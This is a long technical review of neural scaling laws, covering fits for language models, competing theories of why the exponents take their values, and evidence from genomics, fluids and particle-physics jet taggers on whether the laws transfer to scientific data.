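# Do Neural Scaling Laws from Language Models Hold for Scientific Data?

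## What a scaling law says and what it would mean for one to transfer

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, this relation is unusually regular. Error falls as a power law as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow, so a curve fitted to small models can predict the error of large ones. AI companies use such curves to plan training runs. Researchers now train similar models on genomes, proteins, cells, molecules, materials, weather records and telescope observations. Whether the same curves hold for these data affects whether a laboratory with a fixed budget should spend it on a larger model, more computing time or more measurements.

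The error here is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model does its training task on held-out data. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), while a protein model's may be to fill in a hidden amino acid. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. A loss of 1.94 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens was about 14 percent.

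*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a notation that is now common. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the dataset size, measured in tokens for text and in units such as cells, atoms or samples for other data. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

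In this formula, D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. If a model trains on the same billion distinct tokens four times, D is four billion. One complete pass through the data is called an epoch, and D equals the number of distinct tokens processed if training lasts no more than one epoch.

### The two-term law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as a constant plus two terms that shrink:

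L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor of text would sometimes miss the next word, because several words could follow, and E estimates that remaining uncertainty. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about 21 percent, and doubling the data reduces B/D^β by about 18 percent, but neither changes E.

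Gopher is a language model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a model penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251, for a loss of 1.993. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.084 and 0.163, for a loss of 1.937. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, still slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

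A flattening loss curve can therefore have more than one cause. If the loss stops falling as the model grows, there may be too little data, or the loss may be close to E. If it stops falling as the dataset grows, the model may be too small to use the extra data (a capacity bottleneck).

### How researchers fit it

One way is to compare runs at equal compute. The researcher fixes a budget and trains models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows, so smaller models get more tokens. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have trained on too few tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine results. The best model size grew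 as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. This method doesn't require a formula for the loss, but it doesn't estimate E or give separate values for α and β.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five numbers in the two-term formula jointly, by fitting it to the final losses of more than 400 models with roughly 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, and started the search from many initial guesses to avoid settling on a poor local solution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later disputed the fit's confidence intervals.

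The joint fit works only if N and D vary independently across the runs. If every run uses a model of the same size, A/N^α is a constant, and no number of loss measurements can separate it from E. Scientific studies often have few runs, so it is worth checking whether the researchers varied N, D, or both before believing a reported floor E.

### The compute-optimal split

Once the formula is in hand, the best use of a fixed budget follows from a short calculation. Since C = 6ND, a model of size N can process D = C/(6N) tokens, and the loss becomes

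L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the middle term and swells the last one. Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β: at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = G⁻¹(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best model size grows with compute raised to the power β/(α+β), where β is the exponent for data. If β is large, the data penalty falls quickly as data are added, so data soon stop limiting the loss and most new compute should go to parameters. With the rounded values for text, β/(α+β) is 0.45 (the paper prints 0.46), so model and data should grow at nearly the same rate.

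That result is the source of a well-known rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The ratio also depends on A and B, and therefore on the data and on what counts as a token. Even for text, the joint fit gives higher ratios, about 27 for a model with one billion parameters and 61 for one with 67 billion. There is no reason to expect a ratio of 20 when the data are counted in cells or atoms.

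### From 2017 to Chinchilla

Early work on scaling laws covered images and speech as well as language. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) measured how error fell with training data in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, where most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. They also described three stretches of a learning curve: a flat start where the model can do little better than guess, a power-law stretch, and a second flat stretch where irreducible error dominates.

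In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues extended this to model size and compute for text, across six orders of magnitude in N and eight in C, but only a little over two in D. Their exponents were 0.076 for N, 0.095 for D and 0.050 for C. They concluded that most new compute should go to larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

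Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law plus a constant to images, video, paired images and text, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The table shows some of their results beside earlier figures for text.

| Data | Exponent for N | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
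| Text | 0.070 | none | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 3.12 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 2.64 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.28 | C^0.69 |

The exponents in the second column differ by a factor of more than three. The last column hardly varies, and Henighan and colleagues considered an exponent of about 0.7 nearly universal.

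Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues revised that number for text to about 0.5. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally declines over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that it contributed to the preference for large models. Many of the earlier models were also small, with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new split with Chinchilla, which scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam-like questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, a model four times larger.

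Henighan and colleagues estimated their exponents, including those for images and videos, before that correction, so the exponents may agree across domains partly because they were all estimated the same way.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

The least demanding claim is that the loss on scientific data follows a power law at all. The evidence for this is only as good as the range it covers, because many curves look straight on logarithmic axes over a factor of ten. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in their review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, that the functional form may itself be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

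A stronger claim is that the exponents match those of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the exponent for text to measurable properties of language, including how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more preceding text. If that is right, DNA would have the same exponent only if it happened to have the same statistics.

Exponents are also hard to compare because they depend on how the experiment is run and which formula is fitted. For text alone, the exponent for N is 0.076 in the fit of Kaplan and colleagues and 0.34 in that of Hoffmann and colleagues, probably in large part because only the latter subtracts a floor. In the translation experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the exponent was about 0.13 when the model grew with the data, and 0.30 or 0.36 for models of fixed size with a constant added to the formula. For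 the same photographs, the exponent is 0.24 or 0.13 depending on their resolution. An exponent for scientific data may therefore differ from the one for text because of such choices, or match it by accident.

Another claim is that the compute-optimal split carries over, so that a biologist could use the recipe that works for text. The growth rates in the split depend only on the ratio of α to β, so two domains could have quite different exponents and still share growth rates, which is roughly the pattern in the table above. But the whole recipe, including the number of tokens per parameter, carries over only if A and B also match. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data in other kinds of data but did not test it there. Their growth rates for a collection of computer code, 0.53 and 0.47, were close to those for ordinary text.

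The most demanding claim, and the one working scientists care about, is that lower loss makes a model more useful, meaning better at downstream tasks such as predicting what a mutation does to a protein. For text, this link has been reliable enough that people seldom question it, and Chinchilla's exam results are one example. But loss and downstream performance can also change separately. Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify photographs and found that classification kept improving with model size even after the pretraining loss had leveled off. Conversely, a protein model might lower its loss by getting better at something unrelated to the mutation, without predicting the mutation's effect any better.

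### How scientific data differ from text

Measurement noise is the difference with the most direct evidence. Text has typing errors, but a cell measurement can miss most of what is there. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, note that many methods for reading gene activity in single cells detect any given RNA molecule with a probability well below 50 percent. They trained 1,670 models on cell, image and protein data with increasing amounts of added noise. Because the loss is not comparable between noise levels, they measured how much information a model's internal representation carried about a fact withheld from training, such as the age of the embryo a cell came from. With more cells, this information rose along a saturating power law. With cleaner measurements it followed a different, logarithmic curve:

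I(η) = I_max − ½ log₂[(η/η̄ + 1)/(η/η̄ + 2^(−2·I_max))]

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio, I_max is the information that a noiseless measurement would allow, and η̄ is the ratio at which the model comes within half a bit of that maximum. The two-term law does not include η. In noisy data, E includes the instrument's errors as well as natural variability, so a better instrument could lower E even though more cells and parameters would not.

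Scientific samples are often correlated. Today's weather resembles yesterday's, and related species have related proteins. A dataset's redundancy is the degree to which its items repeat information found in other items. Its diversity is the range of distinct cases it covers. Its effective data is the amount of independent data that would be equally useful. For example, *Fluid Intelligence* (2025), a paper on AI models of fluid flow, describes a dataset of 487 simulations of air flowing around variants of a single car body. Each simulation divides easily into 1,000 subsets of 100,000 points, so the dataset can be counted as 487,000 training items or as 487 shapes. It is not obvious which count to use as D in the formula.

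Scaling laws for text describe cross-entropy, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token from a finite set. Many scientific quantities are continuous. Models of weather or fluids output fields of numbers, and their builders usually measure the average size of the error, so E is no longer an entropy. The exponent also depends on the error measure. When E is negligible, the exponent for mean squared error is twice the exponent for its square root. If the training data come from a simulator, even a model that reproduces the simulator perfectly will have the same errors about the real world.

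Designers can build physical knowledge that has no equivalent in text into a network. For example, if a molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates, they can build in that symmetry so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples. Lavie and colleagues cite evidence that this may slightly worsen the exponent but greatly reduce the coefficient, which would help most when data are scarce. *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026), a study of models that compute how to run an electricity grid, says the effect of physical constraints on scaling remains largely unexamined. It also identifies another variable with no counterpart in text, the size of the physical system.

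Finally, instruments or nature may limit the supply of data. There is only one record of the Earth's past weather, and some particle decays happen too rarely to yield much data. Hoffmann and colleagues stayed within about one epoch and left repeated data to later work, so their law does not cover a scientist who has to reuse the same record. Simulation can sometimes produce more data, but it costs money. *Fluid Intelligence* calculates that in realistic cases generating the data costs more than training the model unless the dataset exceeds a critical size. The formula C ≈ 6ND omits the cost of generating data. Even when data is abundant, scale may help little. Particle colliders produce enormous volumes of data, yet *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which studies models of the particle sprays called jets, reports weak gains from scale and rapid saturation, meaning that adding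 more of a resource soon brings little improvement.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Henighan and colleagues and the theoretical paper *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) represent the view that power laws hold for any kind of data. Others work on the assumption that a science may need its own law, as in Gowri and colleagues' law for noise and the fluid-flow paper *Fluid Intelligence*. Many who train models on proteins, cells and materials think that the variety of the data matters more than the volume. Some who test such models against laboratory measurements think that the loss keeps improving but the models do not become more useful.

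## The view that power laws hold for any kind of data

The best-known explanation of neural scaling laws treats training as fitting a curve in many dimensions. It doesn't depend on any property of language, so if it is right, a power law should appear wherever a network learns a smooth relationship from plenty of data. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) set out to explain three observations: loss falls as a power of model size, this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, and different architectures trained on the same data tend to have similar exponents.

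### Cutting a surface into smaller pieces

Suppose a network has to learn a function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. One crude way is to divide the d-dimensional unit cube of inputs into small cubes of side h and store a single value for each. The number of stored values, which stands in for the number of parameters, is N = h^(−d). Halving h multiplies N by 2 in one dimension, by 8 in three, and by 2^d in d dimensions.

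Inside a small cube, a smooth function varies by an amount roughly proportional to h. A single stored value is therefore wrong by about h, and the squared error is about h². Since h = N^(−1/d), the squared error falls as N^(−2/d). A sloping plane fits each cube better. Only the function's curvature then causes error, which is proportional to h², and squaring it gives h⁴:

L(N) − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan used the version with sloping pieces because many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error because, near the right answer, the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities.

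The argument assumes that the variation that matters for the task lies on a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. For instance, pictures of a rigid object turning in space differ in only three angles, however many pixels they contain. The d in the formula is the number of independent directions along this surface, called its intrinsic dimension. If d were the number of pixels in a photograph, which is in the thousands, the exponent would be almost zero.

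With d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, so halving the reducible loss (the part above E) takes four times as many parameters. With d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and the same improvement takes about 1,000 times as many. The loss falls more slowly in high-dimensional problems, but it keeps falling over a wider range of model sizes. At d = 40, halving the piece size h takes about a trillion times as many parameters, so a model can grow by many orders of magnitude before its pieces are small enough for the loss to reach the floor. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest model size still on the power law grows in proportion to d.

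In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues made the same argument for data. If D independent samples are scattered over the surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example is proportional to D^(−1/d). The error of a network that passes smoothly through its training examples depends on this distance, so the exponent for data should also be about 4/d.

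This holds while data are the bottleneck. When the model is the bottleneck, its loss approaches the lowest value possible for its size. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of samples, whatever the data are, because the variance of an average over D samples is proportional to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 here for many combinations of network and dataset. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both behaviors occur together: the resource in short supply has an exponent that depends on the data, and the other has an exponent of 1. A data exponent near 1 may therefore indicate that the model is too small and give little information about the science.

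### Does the measured dimension predict the exponent?

The argument gives only an upper limit on the loss, so the exponent should be at least about 4/d. It equals 4/d only if the function has no special structure that a network could exploit. The argument also assumes independent samples, a continuous surface, and training that makes use of every parameter.

To test it, Sharma and Kaplan generated data with a "teacher", a network with random weights whose output depended on between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teacher, using unlimited fresh examples. They estimated d from the students' internal activations by comparing each point's distances to its nearest neighbors. The estimate agreed closely with 4/α.

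They also found a case where the exponent is predictably larger than 4/d. When the target was the sum of two functions, each with its own three inputs, the measured dimension was about six, but the exponent matched the prediction for three dimensions because the student networks could learn the two functions separately. To the extent that a molecule's energy is a sum of local contributions, the error in predicting it should likewise fall faster than the molecule's total number of coordinates suggests.

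The evidence from natural data is weaker. A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, agreed well with the formula, but three other image datasets gave less clear power laws. Bahri and colleagues also found the relation between dimension and data exponent less clear on standard image datasets than with teacher and student networks.

For text, the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. That measurement is consistent with the inequality but doesn't predict the exponent. The mismatch is larger for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34, which came from a fit that included a floor on the loss and implies a dimension of about 12. Measuring the dimension is also hard, because the method is fairly accurate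 only up to about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of text, it gives only about 7.

Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the 100 classes of one dataset into broader groups left the data exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the images in another dataset changed it strongly. Noisy scientific instruments could therefore change the slope of a scaling curve as well as raise its floor.

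### Power laws inherited from the data

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that the causes of scaling laws are poorly understood, with at least three explanations proposed. In the main alternatives to the manifold explanation, the power law in the loss comes from a power law already in the data.

One version of this view starts from the data's spectrum, which is the share of the variance that each independent pattern in the data explains, ranked from largest to smallest. In natural images, these shares fall roughly as a power of the rank. If the i-th share is proportional to i^−(1+a), and a model trained on D examples captures about the first D patterns, the patterns it misses add up to a loss proportional to D^(−a). Bahri and colleagues derived this result for linear models, which are simple enough to solve.

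The result overlaps with the manifold account, because smoothness on a surface requires the spectrum to fall at a minimum rate, which is lower when the surface has more dimensions. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully found in simulations that the power-law part of the spectrum extends only as far as the number of model features or training examples, whichever is smaller. Increasing only the larger number should therefore improve performance only slightly.

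Another version, in Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), is based on how often items occur. It analyzes a learner that memorizes items and makes errors only on those it has never seen. Suppose the k-th most common item has a probability proportional to k^−(1+α), a form of Zipf's law, which word frequencies approximately follow. After D independent draws, the learner has probably seen every item whose expected count exceeds one, which means roughly the first D^(1/(1+α)) items. The total probability of the remaining items, and therefore the error, is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)), so the data exponent is 0.5 when α = 1. But if there are only ten items, all equally common, the chance of having missed a given one is 0.9^D, and the error falls exponentially.

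*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* provides the most direct evidence that the data determine the exponent. Its formula has no adjustable constants and uses only how much a longer context improves prediction and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The predicted data exponents closely matched those of small language models trained from scratch on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. A biologist could make the same two measurements on a genome before training a model, so this account should be unusually easy to test outside language.

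### Many skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the frequency argument from memorized items to skills. It assumes that good prediction requires many separate pieces of knowledge or ability, such as continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. If the k-th most useful skill helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(1+α), and networks acquire skills in that order, then a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).

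If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for N is α. The network also needs a minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Rare skills reach that minimum only in large datasets, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model, and the exponent for D is β = α/(1+α).

The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for N, whereas the manifold account makes them equal. Published fits for text don't show which is right. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the skill model predicts β = 0.25. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the same runs in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) and obtained 0.35 and 0.37, which are close to equal.

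Michaud and colleagues tested the skill model on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contain an even or odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The measured exponents only partly matched the predicted ones. For the number of training steps, the model predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45.

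Michaud and colleagues then looked for skills in a small language model. They grouped 10,000 tokens into clusters for which the model would adjust its parameters in similar ways, and treated each cluster as a skill. Cluster size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the scaling curve implied 1.08. This is weak support, because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the method returned about 1.1 on the puzzles, where the true value was 1.4. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, so most tokens would have to depend on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that all learning comes in discrete pieces.

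Whether feature frequencies affect the learning curve may depend on the task. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, built artificial data in which high-level features expand into lower-level ones by fixed rules, a little like a grammar. In classification, the learning curve was S-shaped when all rules were equally frequent and a power law when their frequencies followed Zipf's law. In next-token prediction, the curve was a power law in both cases, with the same long-run exponent. A classifier and a next-token predictor trained on the same scientific data could therefore have differently shaped learning curves.

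### From random graphs to English

Barkeshli and colleagues generated training data without power laws. They connected about 8,000 nodes at random with about 50,000 edges, so that most nodes had a similar number of neighbors. Each training sequence was a random walk on this graph, in which every neighbor of the current node was equally likely to come next. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities followed a power law. The researchers trained two-layer transformers of many sizes to predict the next node, in a single pass through the data, and searched over 14 learning rates.

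They then made the data more complex in steps. They started with text from a bigram model of English, which chooses each token according to how often it follows the previous one. Next they used text from small transformers trained on English, which has longer-range patterns, and finally real English text from the web. The table shows average exponents for two-layer transformers, from fits that include a floor. D is the number of distinct tokens.

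| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The loss on random walks follows a power law. On the larger graph, the power-law fit had a mean squared error about 7 times smaller than the best exponential curve for N, and 24 times smaller for D. So the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one.

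The power law in D is not that surprising, because estimating the transition probabilities by counting would also produce one, with an excess loss proportional to 1/D, from sampling error alone. Unlike Hutter's learner, which needs to see an item only once, a learner that estimates probabilities needs many observations. It is harder to explain why the transformers improved more slowly than counting would, with an exponent of 0.75 rather than 1, and why the loss also follows a power law in N.

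The exponents still depend on the data. The exponent for N halves between the bigram model and English. Barkeshli and colleagues describe this as a steady decline with complexity, but nearly all of the decline occurs between the bigram model and the one-layer transformer, and the last three values differ by less than their spread across runs. A power law may therefore be generic even though its exponent is not, so exponents measured on text can't be assumed to apply to proteins.

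Caution is warranted because the fitted exponents changed with the range of runs included, and the random-graph results required careful tuning. Power laws might also develop in the network's internal activations during training, in which case a version of the spectrum account could still be correct. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious continuous surface, so the manifold account does not seem to apply to them. If so, it may not apply directly to DNA or protein sequences either.

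In the same study, Barkeshli and colleagues estimated how best to split compute between model size and data. For two-layer transformers trained on English, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74 when they excluded embedding parameters from the parameter count. These parameters store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. When they were included, model size and data grew at nearly the same rate. Changing the count reproduced most of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, with no change to the learning rate schedule. Whether embedding parameters are counted should matter much less for a DNA model with a vocabulary of a few letters than for a language model with 50,000 tokens.

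### Exponents fixed by the training process

If the power law doesn't come from the data, it may come from the way networks learn. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that for current language models, general mechanisms fix the exponents and the data mainly affect the coefficients. Networks use a function called softmax to turn their outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become confident, the gradients that drive learning shrink, and in their analysis the training-related part of the loss then falls as one over the cube root of training time. With a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the data exponent is also one third. The loss has two other terms, one inversely proportional to the network's width and the other to its depth. N is proportional to depth times width squared, so with the best balance of width and depth,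 the exponent for N is also one third.

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at these values, fitted three families of language models, and found good agreement. The two published data exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' models are 0.28 and 0.37, one below and one above one third. The theory based on language statistics predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that this theory describes early training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens.

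The random-graph exponents are far from one third, but they don't contradict the argument for that value, which assumes a Softmax output and predictions that can become confident. A typical node in the larger graph has about 13 equally likely successors, so even a perfect model's predictions never become confident. The argument also doesn't cover a weather model trained on squared error, which has no Softmax at its output, or biological sequences, where the next letter may remain hard to predict however good the model is.

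### What the theories predict for scientific data

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) generalizes the manifold and frequency accounts and applies them to molecules. It derives its results mathematically and does not test them on scientific models, but it makes the conditions for a power law more explicit.

In their version of the manifold argument, the exponent depends on smoothness as well as dimension. If each parameter helps to describe only one region, the limit on the squared error falls as N^(−2s/d), where s measures how smooth the target is. Setting s = 2 recovers the exponent 4/d. A target with kinks has s = 1, which halves the exponent. Predictions of a quantity that changes behavior sharply, as at a phase transition, should therefore improve more slowly with scale than predictions of a smooth one.

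A molecule's energy does not depend on the three numbers that describe its position or the three that describe its orientation, so a network with this symmetry built in has six fewer dimensions to cover. For five atoms that can move freely, the dimension d falls from 15 to 9, and the exponent 4/d rises from 0.27 to 0.44. For 100 atoms, d falls from 300 to 294, and the exponent rises by only 2 percent. In the evidence that Lavie and colleagues cite, however, symmetry mainly improved the coefficient rather than the exponent. One possible reason is that an ordinary network can learn the symmetry during training and gain the same advantage, as Zhao and Ren acknowledge.

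For data made up of many distinct features, they separate how often a feature occurs from how much it matters. If the frequency of the r-th feature falls as r^(−z) and its contribution to the loss as r^(−b), the data exponent is

β = (b − 1)/z

When the frequency and the contribution fall at the same rate, this exponent matches the one in the models of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues. With b = 1.5 and z = 1.5, for example, β is 0.33. If a laboratory lowered z to 1.1 by collecting more rare cases, β would rise to 0.45. Scientists can often choose what to sample, so under this model they can make the curve steeper.

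The power law holds only while there are rarer features left to find. If the number of features is finite, the remaining error eventually falls exponentially and the loss soon reaches its floor. This could happen with a simulator that has only a few distinct modes of behavior. The manifold account also predicts an early end for simple data, because the power law covers a smaller range of model sizes when d is small. Sharma and Kaplan mention that the surface could also be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. A model would first resolve the wide directions, then have to resolve the thin ones as well to improve further. The curve could bend well before reaching E, and a fit to its early part would be too optimistic.

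All these data exponents assume independent samples, which scientific datasets often lack. Zhao and Ren calculate the effect for the simplest task, estimating an average. If n measurements all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand measurements are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and a million to just under 10. The error would level off almost at once as the raw number of measurements grew, although fresh independent samples would still reduce it.

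Rare states pose a different problem. Proteins switch between shapes, and at equilibrium the probability of a shape falls exponentially with its free energy. If a protein's two shapes differ in free energy by 5 times the thermal energy (Boltzmann's constant times temperature), the rarer one should appear about once in 150 independent observations. If they differ by 10 times the thermal energy, it should appear about once in 22,000. In smaller samples, more data mostly add examples of the common shape, and a loss averaged over all examples may barely reflect the absence of the rare one.

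## Power laws reported in genomics, astronomy and physics

Researchers have reported power laws for particle collisions, starlight, galaxies, DNA and simulated fluids. Some studies varied only the model size or only the amount of data, which can show that error follows a power law but not how best to divide a compute budget between the two. The most thorough studies are in particle physics, where simulators can produce hundreds of millions of labeled examples.

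### Classifying jets

A quark or gluon knocked out in a collision turns into a jet of particles before reaching the detector, and physicists have to infer from those particles what started the jet. Most jets come from light quarks and gluons and are of little interest. A tagger is a model that picks out the rarer jets, such as those from top quarks.

Batson and Kahn (2023), in *Scaling Laws in Jet Classification*, trained six taggers on up to 1.2 million simulated jets. The loss fell as a power of the number of training jets, with exponents from 0.037 to 0.105. Two of the taggers were neural networks, three compared each new jet with similar ones in the training set, and one was a logistic regression, so a power law in training set size is not unique to neural networks. The ranking of the six taggers changed five times as the training set grew.

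The curves of the two neural networks began to flatten above about 200,000 jets. When Batson and Kahn added a floor to the fit, both exponents became much larger and their order reversed, so an exponent fitted without a floor may not show which of two models gains more from data. They also described the same jets in two ways and found that the description with the steeper spectrum had the shallower learning curve, the opposite of what the model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully predicts.

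Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, varied N and D independently. They used JetClass, a public set of 100 million simulated jets in ten classes, and trained each transformer for a single epoch. The two-term law fitted well, with α = 0.44, β = 0.22 and a floor of 0.32. Giving the model more information about each particle lowered the floor, which adding more jets could not have done. When the model received only each particle's direction and momentum, the floor was 0.74. When it received 21 features, including the particle's type and how far its track passed from the collision point, the floor was 0.33. The data exponent barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.23.

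Simulation takes a lot of compute, so physicists usually train on the same jets many times. Vigl and colleagues found that this gets more out of a fixed dataset than a single pass does, but takes about ten times as much compute to reach a given loss as the best single-pass run. The model also has to be large enough to overfit, and the minimum size for this grew roughly as the square root of the number of distinct jets. Above that size, adding parameters did not change the best loss.

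The largest study comes from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports that ATLAS trained taggers on up to 7.7 billion simulated jets, about 25 times as many as its production taggers use, and saw no sign of saturation. But *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the ATLAS exponents as 0.68 for N and 0.07 for D. With β = 0.07, ten times as many jets reduce the data penalty by only 15 percent. ATLAS has not yet shown that the gains remain after the calibration that a tagger needs before physicists can use it on real collisions.

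### A forecast made in advance

Most scientific scaling laws are fits to finished runs. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) fitted the two-term law to 136 small runs on a collection of about one billion jets, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The predicted loss for each larger model was within 0.7 percent of the measured loss.

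That is less impressive than it sounds, because the loss fell only from 0.786 to 0.758 between the smallest and largest of the five models, so the worst error was about a fifth of the whole improvement. All five models also processed three billion jets, only three times the maximum in the fitted runs, so the test extrapolated much less in data than the compute figure suggests. Still, few people in these fields have attempted a real forecast like this one.

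The exponents were about 0.23 for model size (N) and 0.06 for dataset size (D). The fitted loss floor was zero, which can't be right because some jets with different origins look alike. Any floor up to about 0.2 fits nearly as well. The law also implies that the best model for the full collection has at most 100,000 parameters, fewer than any model in the study. Uslu, Nachman and Ré compare this with the rule of thumb from text, which they say gives about 50 million parameters, but they count each jet as one token. Their model splits a jet into about 48 tokens on average, and counting those tokens raises the rule's estimate to 2.5 billion parameters. They suspect that the optimum is so small because a particle carries less information than a word. They did not test this, and redundant jets or ambiguous labels could also make the data exponent small.

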